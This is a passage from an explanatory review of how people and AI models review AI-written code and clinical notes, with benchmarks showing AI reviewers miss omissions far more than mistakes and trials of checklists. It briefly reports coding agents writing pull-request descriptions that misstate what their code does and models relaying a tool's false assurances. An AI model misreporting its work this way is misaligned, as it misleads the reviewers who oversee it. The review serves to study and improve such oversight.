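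Coding agents now propose changes to shared projects by opening pull requests, which people can discuss before merging them into the main program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. About 61% had no recorded review. When there was a review, AI agents had usually written it, and people took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

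Those figures suggest that people neglect agents' work, but a comparison within the same projects changes the picture.

| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | Some review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all popular projects | 33,596 | 61% | 16% |
| By agents, projects that also had pull requests by people in the sample | 9,616 | 29% | 30% |
| By people, the same projects | 5,574 | 35% | 31% |

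In the shared projects, people took part in reviews of agents' code as often as reviews of colleagues' code, so much of the 61% seems to reflect the projects where agents do most of their work.

People's actions during the reviews differed more. On pull requests by agents, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on pull requests by people. Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed technical feedback, so the remaining comments were not all careful criticism. But a project's owner can read a change closely and merge it without leaving any record of having read it.

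Other counts vary with the definition of review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found feedback on 7,408 of 33,596 pull requests (22%), while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of the pull requests it covered. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research projects from 224 organisations and counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received such a review. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

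People may spend more effort reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

All of this measures what reviewers pay attention to, not the defects that remain after review. Duma and colleagues sorted comments by type of interaction instead of technical topic, so their data can't separate requests for missing code from corrections of wrong code. Broken access control was the most common problem in the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues audited, but many of those applications may have had no human review. Access control was also among the categories of defects that most often escaped review at Chromium OS, where people wrote the code and reviewers had to approve every change.

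### Twice the output and a steady revert rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Ten months later, the average developer was opening about twice as many as before, and the company labeled roughly 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

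The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
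| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The extra load seems to explain this better than a lack of interest in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

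If finding omissions takes more reading than finding mistakes, hurried reviews should let through more omissions in particular. The study did not test this. It did find that reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but this does not show that thinner review did no harm.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem and decides that removing the whole change is the best response. A website that doesn't check who owns an invoice works normally for every honest customer, so nobody has a reason to revert the change. If a security tester finds the gap, a programmer will probably add the missing check and keep the rest. That counts as a bug fix, so the revert rate doesn't include the omission.

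Each developer's reverts also increased, even though their share of pull requests fell. At the usage levels of April 2026, each developer had 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. He and colleagues also checked whether authors opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written code, and found no increase relative to new features. A crash can show up within two weeks, but an attacker or auditor often needs longer to find a missing permission check.

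He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The study is good evidence that review became thinner at one enthusiastic company, but it provides almost no evidence about how many omissions got through.

Reviewers also use AI to decide where to look. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study of developers, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to prioritize changes. This could help a tired reviewer, but it could also repeat the pattern from mammography, where readers were less likely to mark cancers that the software had not marked.

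### What the review screen leaves out

Most review tools show a diff, which is a comparison of the old and new versions of the code. It marks the lines that someone added or removed, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose an online shop wants to lock suspended customers out of their accounts, and an agent proposes this change, with plus signs marking the new lines:

```
  def log_in(account):
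+     if account.suspended:
+         return refuse()
      return start_session(account)
```

Both new lines are correct. But the shop also logs customers in automatically after a password reset, and the code for that is in another file. The agent did not change that file, so it does not appear in the diff. A suspended customer can still log in by resetting the password, and a reviewer could approve every line without seeing anything wrong.

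If the agent had deleted an existing check from the password file, the diff would have shown the deleted line, usually in red. A diff doesn't highlight a check that was never written. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, the agent that protected only its new functions made a real omission of this kind.

Braz and colleagues used a screen modelled on Gerrit, a popular review tool, and showed enough code to reveal each flaw. The 21% who noticed that the number of holiday days was unchecked could see the function that needed the check. An omission in a file not shown on screen would presumably be harder to catch, but their experiment did not include one.

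Reviewers who know a system can sometimes make up for not seeing all of its code. At the company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, reviewers received only the new and modified lines but occasionally pointed out defects in other parts of the program. Most of them worked in the same area of the code as the author. A reviewer who is unfamiliar with an open-source project, or who has twice as many pull requests to review as last year, is less likely to remember details such as a password page also logging people in.

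The link between directories and missed defects at Chromium OS may have a related cause. When a change spans many directories, the reviewer has to work out from many fragments how the parts connect. Such changes are also larger and harder to understand in general, which could explain the link too.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

A pull request normally opens with a description of the change, and agents write their own. The agent in the shop example might write, "Suspended customers can no longer access their accounts." That sentence is false, so the pull request has a mistake in its description as well as an omission in its code.

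This could make the problem easier to find, because the reviewer has a claim to test and can ask how else customers get into their accounts. But a reviewer who believes the sentence may read the two new lines, see that they seem to match the description, and stop looking.

Duma and colleagues cite research by Gong and colleagues on agents' pull requests whose descriptions don't match the code. Projects were less likely to accept these pull requests and took longer to merge the ones they did accept. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches and asked for corrections, or the changes may have been worse or more complicated in other ways. Neither result shows how often reviewers approved a change that lacked something the agent claimed to have included.

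Even an accurate description can leave a reviewer unaware of an omission. "Refuses suspended customers at log-in" is true of the example, and a reviewer who uses it as the specification will find that the code matches it. Nothing in the description or the diff would remind them of the password page.

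## Benchmarks of AI models as reviewers

An AI model is now often the first reviewer of a draft. At the software company that doubled its output, automated reviews became common while human review declined. A person who looks only at the problems the model flags won't see the ones it missed. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. In it, eight models reviewed 100 pull requests, and none found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *SWE-PRBench* does not separate omissions from mistakes. In most benchmarks that do, models miss omissions much more often than mistakes.

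### Notes with one known error

Fox and colleagues built the most careful test, a set of 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair has a complete note and a copy with one error. The team removed a fact from 298 of the copies, and in the other 202 it added a false statement or altered a true one.

The team could not use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, because none of the notes it audited matched their transcripts. Instead, an AI model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Other AI checks then looked for facts that the transcript did not support, trivial facts, and information that could only have come from another source. To test the method, the team ran it on 27 consultations it had written itself. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human-written lists. The team used the AI model's lists to correct the clinicians' notes, and the corrected notes became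 the complete versions.

To remove a fact, the team had one AI model find every place where the note stated it and a model from a different family check the result. The check changed the result for 23% of the facts. After the deletion, models from two families confirmed that the fact was completely gone, no other fact had been removed, and the note still read naturally.

As described in the section on measurement, 44% of these attempts failed, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note had obviously been cut. Some targets also contained several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history, so there was no single statement to remove. The team discarded the failures. Because clinical notes often repeat information, it also made pairs that deliberately kept part of the fact. Of the 293 omissions used for scoring, 150 were complete, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left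 a full restatement elsewhere in the note.

### How the AI reviewers did

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI reviewer, all using the same GPT model and given both the transcript and the note. The versions differed in three ways. The model checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The team asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

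The main measure was how often the reviewer rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions scored between 79% and 94% on added or altered content, but only between 50% and 63% on omissions.

A Gemini model showed the same pattern in two of the versions, scoring 95% and 96% on added or altered content and 55% and 68% on omissions. The result for mistakes also has some outside support, because the best version scored 83% on wrong statements from a separate collection that physicians had labelled. Fox and colleagues have no such check for omissions, and they say the main open question is whether independent clinicians would regard the missing facts as documentation failures.

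These scores also overstate how well the reviewers would do in a hospital, which has only one version of each note and can't compare it with a complete one. When the reviewers judged notes one at a time, the reviewer versions that checked completeness with yes-or-no answers flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best version that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

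### Why better instructions did not help

Fox and colleagues then tried the usual ways of improving an AI reviewer on their company's own, whose instructions said that omissions were not errors. When they deleted that line, detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. When they replaced it with an instruction to report omissions, detection rose to 25.6%, but the reviewer still flagged 12.1% of complete notes and rated the flawed note lower only 56% of the time.

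Asking a model eight times instead of once improved the omission score by about four points on average. Repeated votes can cancel out random slips, but they add little if the model overlooks a missing allergy every time.

The team also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on the failures, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used.

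Fox and colleagues think these changes failed because "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check. The psychology experiments suggested a similar explanation for people.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

If that explanation is right, a reviewer should do better with a list of specific facts to look for. For the blood-pressure summary, the reviewer would first read the report and write down "two people stopped after fainting", then check whether the summary mentions it.

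Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the multi-step method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another step drops doubtful facts and grades the importance of the rest, and a final step checks whether each remaining fact is in the note. The system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The single-prompt method used a prompt from GEPA's first run that told the model to list the facts and check them one by one. The prompt did poorly at first because the team had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and kept its answers short, to match the cost limits of reviewers in everyday use. It worked when the team allowed more reasoning. The model gave most of the complete notes 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any note that scored lower.

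| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary reviewer that gave scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Multi-step method | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single-prompt method | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on critical omissions. The multi-step method caught 39.7% of them and the single prompt caught 58.9%. The multi-step method cost about $0.45 a note and identified the missing fact. The single prompt cost about $0.05 a note but gave only a score, so a doctor would have to reread the transcript to find out what was wrong.

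Giving the reviewer a list of facts helped it catch omissions, but asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped more. On pairs kept out of the prompt searches, an ordinary reviewer scored 57% on omissions. Adding the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for separate verdicts raised it to 79%. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an overall score. Complete notes contained on average 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

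More reasoning without the list-and-check procedure also raised the ordinary reviewer from 57% to 67%. But it improved the detection of added and altered content too, so it did not close the gap.

The results call for caution because Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, and designed the multi-step method themselves. The method also resembles the way they built the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. They answer that a simpler list-and-check method with different prompts scored about as well, at 80%. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the multi-step method and an ordinary reviewer disagreed, without saying which had reached which verdict. The physician agreed with the multi-step method on all ten, but is one of the paper's authors.

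The multi-step method was also worse at noticing mistakes. It scored 66% on added or altered content, compared with 94% for the best ordinary reviewers, because a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. The single prompt scored 98%. A hospital using the multi-step method would need another check for mistakes.

Other researchers also start from the source. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same summary. A small drop suggests that the summary left the fact out. Lin and colleagues' detector found more clinician-confirmed omissions than a pipeline of AI models did.

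### Repeated facts and real notes

Neither method could detect the deletion when a note stated a fact twice and the team deleted only one mention. The multi-step method flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate at which it flagged complete notes.

It is debatable whether a reviewer should flag a fact as omitted when it still appears in the note. In 55 of the 61 cases the team built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only in the usual section would miss it. But in 37 of the 61 it was in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note could find it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat these cases as misplaced facts.

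The results also changed when the team ran both methods on real notes. It used 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission confirmed by the team's earlier audit. The multi-step method flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had confirmed no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags on notes with no confirmed errors may be correct, because the audit was strict and probably missed real gaps.

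After the team reset the threshold for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold on its own notes, and would first need a set that someone has checked carefully. The multi-step method still seems to have named the same missing fact as the audit in 34 of the 45 notes it flagged correctly.

### Extra words and missing words

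Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar gap with a much simpler task. They gave models lists of English words that can have a particular meaning, based on the dictionary database WordNet. Some lists were correct, some included two wrong words, and some were missing two right ones. The models had to say which words to remove and which to add.

The smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, caught planted extra words about six to seven times as often as missing ones. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) caught 71% of the extra words and 10% of the missing ones, and the 14-billion version caught 86% and 15%. The 72-billion version caught 38% of the missing words, but some of that improvement came from guessing more. It suggested an average of 5.5 unneeded additions to each correct list, compared with about 1.1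 for the smaller models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, at first seemed to nearly close the gap. In one test, Chen and colleagues showed it 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that fit. The model only had to go through the 15 words, without recalling anything. It caught 94% of the extra words and 64% of the missing ones. However, it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them.

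Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing words, and the 9 could be chance (95% confidence interval −1 to 20). The d' values are roughly 1.2 and 0.2. The subtraction is somewhat harsh because a detection requires the right word, while any unneeded edit counts as a false alarm. But the same rule applies to both kinds of error.

On the WordNet lists, GPT-5.1 scored 20 points for extra words and −27 for missing ones. The negative score means it suggested additions more often when nothing was missing than when something was. This score is less reliable than the first, because WordNet lacks some synonyms and the model may have been right to suggest them.

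Chen and colleagues also explain why the gap isn't only a weakness of current models. A reviewer who could always tell whether a given word belongs on the list would find every extra word by checking each word on the page. To find a missing word, the reviewer would have to think of it first, and couldn't be sure none remained without checking every possible word or knowing how many there should be. The same argument applies to people.

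Omissions are not always hard to find. When the rule was simple, letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering raised its score for producing a complete list from 67 to 98 out of 100. When models had to write tests for a program from a prose description, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not help GPT-5.1. A missing fact in a clinical note is more like the second task, because no simple rule determines what belongs there.

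### AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models the original and edited versions of a document and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests, with about 10% of the lines removed. A short computer program could solve the task perfectly.

The 14 models' average scores ranged from 14.7 to 71.2, on a scale where 100 means naming every missing line and no others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest. Pull requests were the hardest, and no model scored above 40.0 on them. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern because a good draft may have only one important omission.

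For comparison, three of the models had to find lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on pull requests. But the added lines came from *Harry Potter*, which stands out more in a pull request than a plausible false statement would in a clinical note. Fox and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding clinical statements.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism in transformers, the design behind most language models. Attention lets a model draw on relevant parts of a text as it writes, but a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in place of each deletion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7 to 64.9, and the other models tested also improved.

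This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where the gap is, which would help any reviewer, human or AI. Adding markers isn't a practical remedy, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

There are few newer results. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making AI tests easier to reproduce, reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On pull requests, it scored 23.4 and 44.7 in two reconstructions of the test, so the score depends partly on the setup.

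Finding a deleted line of verse therefore no longer seems difficult for a good model. But Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and these results can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on pull requests. Fu and colleagues had also warned that a perfect score would not prove that models handle omissions well in general, because real reviewers rarely have a complete original to check the work against line by line.

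### Do people and models miss the same things?

Fox and colleagues suggest that catching more mistakes than omissions is characteristic of AI reviewers, because the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of each. The best AI methods caught a similar share of the omissions but a larger share of the mistakes.

The comparison is weak, however, because the physicians' omissions left clues on the screen, while many of the facts that Fox and colleagues removed left no trace in the note. People might show the same gap as the models on those notes, but Fox and colleagues did not have clinicians review the full set.

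Even if people miss omissions and mistakes equally often, a person and a model could still miss the same omissions. To catch one, both have to come up with a fact that isn't in the text, and both may rely on a source that seems to have checked for it.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, showed this second problem in AI models that look for security flaws in code. They gave the models notes that appeared to come from an automated analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing check was present, and others contained a false alarm that a check was missing. The false assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

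Telling the models to be more sceptical did not reliably help. Having a model verify each of the tool's claims separately recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, while another's gain was smaller and could have been chance. Without that step, a model can pass on the tool's false assurance to a person, who sees a report with no warnings.

An invented example shows how this could affect what gets approved. Suppose 100 AI-drafted notes contain a mistake and another 100 contain an omission. An AI reviewer flags 50 of the mistakes and 10 of the omissions, and the doctor corrects everything it flags. Without any flags, the doctor would catch 30% of each kind.

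| Arrangement | Mistakes approved | Omissions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI reviewer, and the doctor checks unflagged notes as carefully as before | 35 | 63 |
| AI reviewer, and the doctor catches half as many errors in unflagged notes | About 43 | About 77 |

If the doctor stays careful, the AI reviewer helps catch more of both kinds of error, though it helps much less with omissions. If the doctor checks less carefully because a note has no flags, fewer mistakes but more omissions get through than if the doctor had worked alone. The share of errors the doctor catches unaided could plausibly fall by half, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment caught less than half as many dangerous medicines when the alerts were wrong as when there were no alerts.

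## Trials of checklists and structured reading

AI reviewers caught more omissions when they had to give a separate verdict on each fact in a list. A checklist could help human reviewers in the same way, by replacing "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the summary mention side effects?" Reviewers would then only have to look for side effects, without having to think of them first.

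A fixed checklist covers only the kinds of omission its writer foresaw, and it can miss some omissions even of those kinds. If a blood-pressure summary mentioned that one person had a headache but left out two who fainted, a reviewer would still answer "yes" to "Does the summary mention side effects?" More specific questions would catch more of these cases, but reviewers are less likely to read a long list properly.

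### Four ways to read a document

Software engineers began testing lists against other methods decades ago, as part of software inspection. Several reviewers read the same document separately to look for faults, and then usually meet to combine their findings. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, describe three ways of doing the reading:

- In ad hoc reading, reviewers look for any fault they can find and rely on their own experience.
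- In checklist reading, every reviewer also gets the same list of questions or typical faults.
- In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a written procedure for finding particular kinds of fault, and the team divides the kinds among its members.

Perspective-based reading is a form of scenario-based reading in which each reviewer reads a document as someone who will have to use it, such as a designer or a tester. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues applied it to requirements documents, which state what a planned program must do. A reviewer reading as a tester, for example, works out test cases from the requirements.

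This kind of reading could reveal omissions that aren't on any checklist. Suppose a reviewer tries to write a test of what a system does when a water tank is too full, but the requirements don't cover that case. The reviewer will notice the gap because they can't finish the test.

### Experiments on requirements documents

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested ad hoc, checklist and scenario reading on 48 graduate students in teams of three. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in a follow-up paper with the same main title. Each team inspected the requirements for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and for a car's cruise control, which had 26. The researchers had not planted any of these faults.

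The checklist covered both omissions and mistakes. One question, for instance, was about what should happen if input arrives faster than the system can process it. The three scenarios dealt with inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions. The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found.

| Reviewers | Document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
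|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students | Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals | Water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row and the checklist did worst. Among students, the gap between the checklist and ad hoc reading could be due to chance. Among professionals, the gap was statistically significant, but each average for professionals comes from only two teams.

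All the reviewers, including the ad hoc ones, received a classification of faults. Half of it covered types of omission, such as missing functions and missing performance requirements, which may be why the longer checklist added nothing. Teams that began with scenarios kept using them for the second document, and Porter and Votta could not rule out that those teams were better to start with.

Neither set of team averages separates omissions from mistakes. The nearest result comes from the review by Porter and colleagues, who report that reviewers using scenarios were better than others at finding the faults their scenarios targeted, and no worse at finding other faults. This is mildly encouraging for finding omissions, since one scenario targeted missing functions. But the result combines all three scenarios, and the one for missing functions also covered ambiguous functions, which the researchers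 classified as mistakes.

Other teams then repeated the experiment with the same two documents. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises the results.

| Where | Setting | Participants | Did scenarios find more faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | University | 48 | Yes |
| Lucent Technologies | Company | 18 | Yes |
| Bari | University | 30 | No |
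| Strathclyde | University | 50 | Only in the cruise-control document |
| Linköping | University | 24 | No |

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no overall advantage for scenarios in their Bari study, *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. According to Regnell and colleagues, the Bari reviewers were not even better at finding the faults their scenarios targeted, so the encouraging result about targeted faults is doubtful too.

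A later analysis of all five studies suggested two explanations. Reviewers in the two successful studies knew the notation of the documents better, and they were in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. If that is right, structured reading may help most when reviewers already understand the subject, but the data could not test either explanation. Porter and Votta's involvement may also have affected the results, since they worked on both successful studies and none of the three independent teams fully reproduced their result.

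### Reading as a tester or a designer

One argument for perspective-based reading is that people reading from different perspectives should find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten each reading as a user, a tester or a designer. The three groups found similar numbers of faults and did not differ significantly in which faults they found. Three people reading from different perspectives may therefore find no more faults than three people reading from the same one.

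*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on the technique. For requirements documents, teams using perspective-based reading found more faults than teams reading ad hoc, but fewer than teams using checklists. The analysis found strong signs of researcher bias, so even the estimated advantage over ad hoc reading may be too high.

Perspective-based reading did better than checklists in an experiment on code. In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) trained 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in both methods. Each developer used one method on one piece of code and the other method on another. Each piece came with a specification, was 375 to 915 lines long and had 8 to 16 known defects, most of them planted.

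The checklist had 27 questions about typical problems in C programs, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it. For perspective-based reading, one member of each pair read as a code analyst, writing a description of what each function does and comparing it with the specification. The other read as a tester, working out test cases, tracing what the code would do with them, and comparing the result with the specification.

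In all three runs of the experiment, pairs found roughly 9 to 15 percentage points more of the defects when they used perspectives. The smallest difference could be due to chance, but the combined result was clear.

The checklist consisted of general questions about C, while both perspectives required the reader to consult the specification. A reviewer can answer a question about variables without noticing that a required function is missing, but comparing the code with the specification might reveal it. The code analyst's procedure also resembles the code reading that Basili and Selby tested, in which people found omissions about as often as mistakes. However, Laitenberger and colleagues' main results combine all kinds of defect, so they do not show whether omissions account for the difference between the methods' results. A checklist drawn from the specification might have worked as well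 as the perspectives.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, separated the effect of a checklist from the effect of just telling people what to look for. They asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review 160 lines of website registration code with two security flaws. The code could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

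The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no special instructions. The second was told to look for security problems. The third got the same instruction and a list of 22 questions adapted from a standard security checklist. The fourth got the same instruction and only the seven questions relevant to this code.

| Group | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
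|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, with seven relevant questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure in the table, but its own count is 28 of 41 people, which is 68%.

Instructions made reviewers much more likely to find the flaws. The detection rate across both flaws was 12% without instructions and 54% in the three instructed groups, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

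Neither list added a measurable benefit. For the log flaw, all three instructed groups did equally well. For MD5, the group given the short list did seven points better than the group given only the instruction, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points worse to 28 points better. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic benefit but leaves a smaller, useful one possible.

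Reviewers' explanations suggest that the lists did so little because asking whether code uses a safe method helps only reviewers who can tell which methods are safe. Many who found the MD5 flaw already knew that MD5 was unsafe and didn't need a reminder, while some who missed it did not know. One reviewer who had a list said of MD5, "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice."

The checklists may also have done little because both flaws were mistakes visible in the code. A checklist should help most with omissions, when the reviewer would not otherwise think of the question. In the earlier experiment by the same research group, a general warning helped few of the people who had missed that the code did not check the number of holiday days. A specific question, such as "Can this number be negative?", might help where general warnings fail, but the 2022 experiment could not test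 this because its code had no missing check.

A study that Braz and colleagues cite suggests that instructions can prevent some omissions when people write code. Forty computer science students wrote code to store passwords. None of the 20 whose instructions didn't mention security stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution included some protection. But these students knew exactly what they had to protect, unlike a reviewer told only to "look for security problems."

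### Reminding peer reviewers what a paper should report

Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT list what a scientific paper should include, so trials of them come closer to testing whether lists help with omissions. Most of these trials measure how complete the paper is after review, not what the reviewers noticed.

*Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* is the plan for a trial in which journals would randomly assign papers reporting randomised trials to one of two groups. Reviewers of papers in one group would get a short explanation of the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items and a request to check for them. Papers in the other group would go through the journal's usual review process. Assessors would then work out what share of the ten items each published paper reported adequately.

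*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reported two randomised trials of such reminders. The reminders did not make the published papers clearly more complete in either trial.

More direct help worked better in a small trial at *BMJ Open*. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly assigned 24 papers to the usual process or to an extra check by a researcher who knew CONSORT well. The papers that got the extra check had more complete reporting.

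The most likely reason for the different results is how much work the list left to other people. For a reminder to improve a paper, the reviewer has to check each item, notice what is missing and ask for it, and then the author has to add it. An expert who checks the paper against the guideline does most of this work. The trials also differ in other ways, and 24 papers are too few to settle the question. The reminder trials measured the finished paper, so their results don't show whether reviewers overlooked missing items or authors ignored requests to add them.

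Giving the list to authors earlier may not be enough either. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) compared writing templates that included guideline items with simply telling authors which guideline to use. They found no reliable evidence that the templates improved reporting.

### What lists cost

Structured reading can take longer than using a checklist. In the first run at Bosch, reviewers spent an average of 146 minutes reading with a perspective and 115 minutes with the checklist. In the third run, they spent 151 minutes with a perspective and 168 with the checklist. Perspectives took less time per defect found in all three runs. Even so, when Laitenberger and colleagues asked reviewers which method was easiest to use, 57% chose the checklist and 18% chose perspectives.

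Careful reading of any kind is slow. Porter and colleagues cite a study at IBM in which inspections found significantly more defects when the team covered fewer than 125 lines of code an hour. At that pace, the typical 61-line pull request at the company that doubled its output with AI would take about half an hour. A checklist would add to the reading time, so hurried reviewers may skip it or fill it in from memory.

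People can also tick boxes without doing the checks. In the security experiment, the software warned reviewers who left questions unanswered, yet 22 of the 41 people with the seven-question list missed the log flaw. A few participants said they had read the list only after finishing the review, or had not considered it at all.

Laitenberger and colleagues point out that an ordinary checklist does not require reviewers to record how they reached an answer. An older method, active design review, asks reviewers to do things that require studying the document, such as writing a short piece of code that uses the design. For an AI-written clinical note, the equivalent might be asking the doctor to copy the patient's allergies from the transcript instead of ticking "allergies recorded". That would be harder to fake but would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

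The most serious risk of using a checklist to find omissions is that reviewers stop thinking about anything not on the list, as people did with the shortened fault trees. Organisations often build checklists from faults they have found before, so a list can leave out whole types of fault that nobody has noticed yet. The evidence that this harms reviews is mixed. In the original requirements experiment, scenarios covered only about half of the faults the checklist did, but reviewers who used scenarios were no worse at finding other faults.

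These trials all used documents or code that people wrote, so their results may not carry over fully to AI drafts. Fixed lists should be most useful where AI models repeatedly leave out the same things. For example, the scribes that Draper and colleagues tested often omitted smoking habits and family history, and two questions would cover both. But a general list for summaries of patients' records would probably not include the kidney-transplant tests that one physician found missing. A reviewer would need a list drawn from that patient's own records to check for those.

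## Trials of completeness prompts and omission flags

An AI model can draw up such a list by comparing the patient's records with the summary. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and Google DeepMind, built a tool that does this and tested it with clinicians. The tool leaves the AI-written summary unchanged but adds red flags to sentences in it that the source does not seem to support, and blue flags to sentences in the source that seem important and missing from the summary.

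### How CARE decides what to flag

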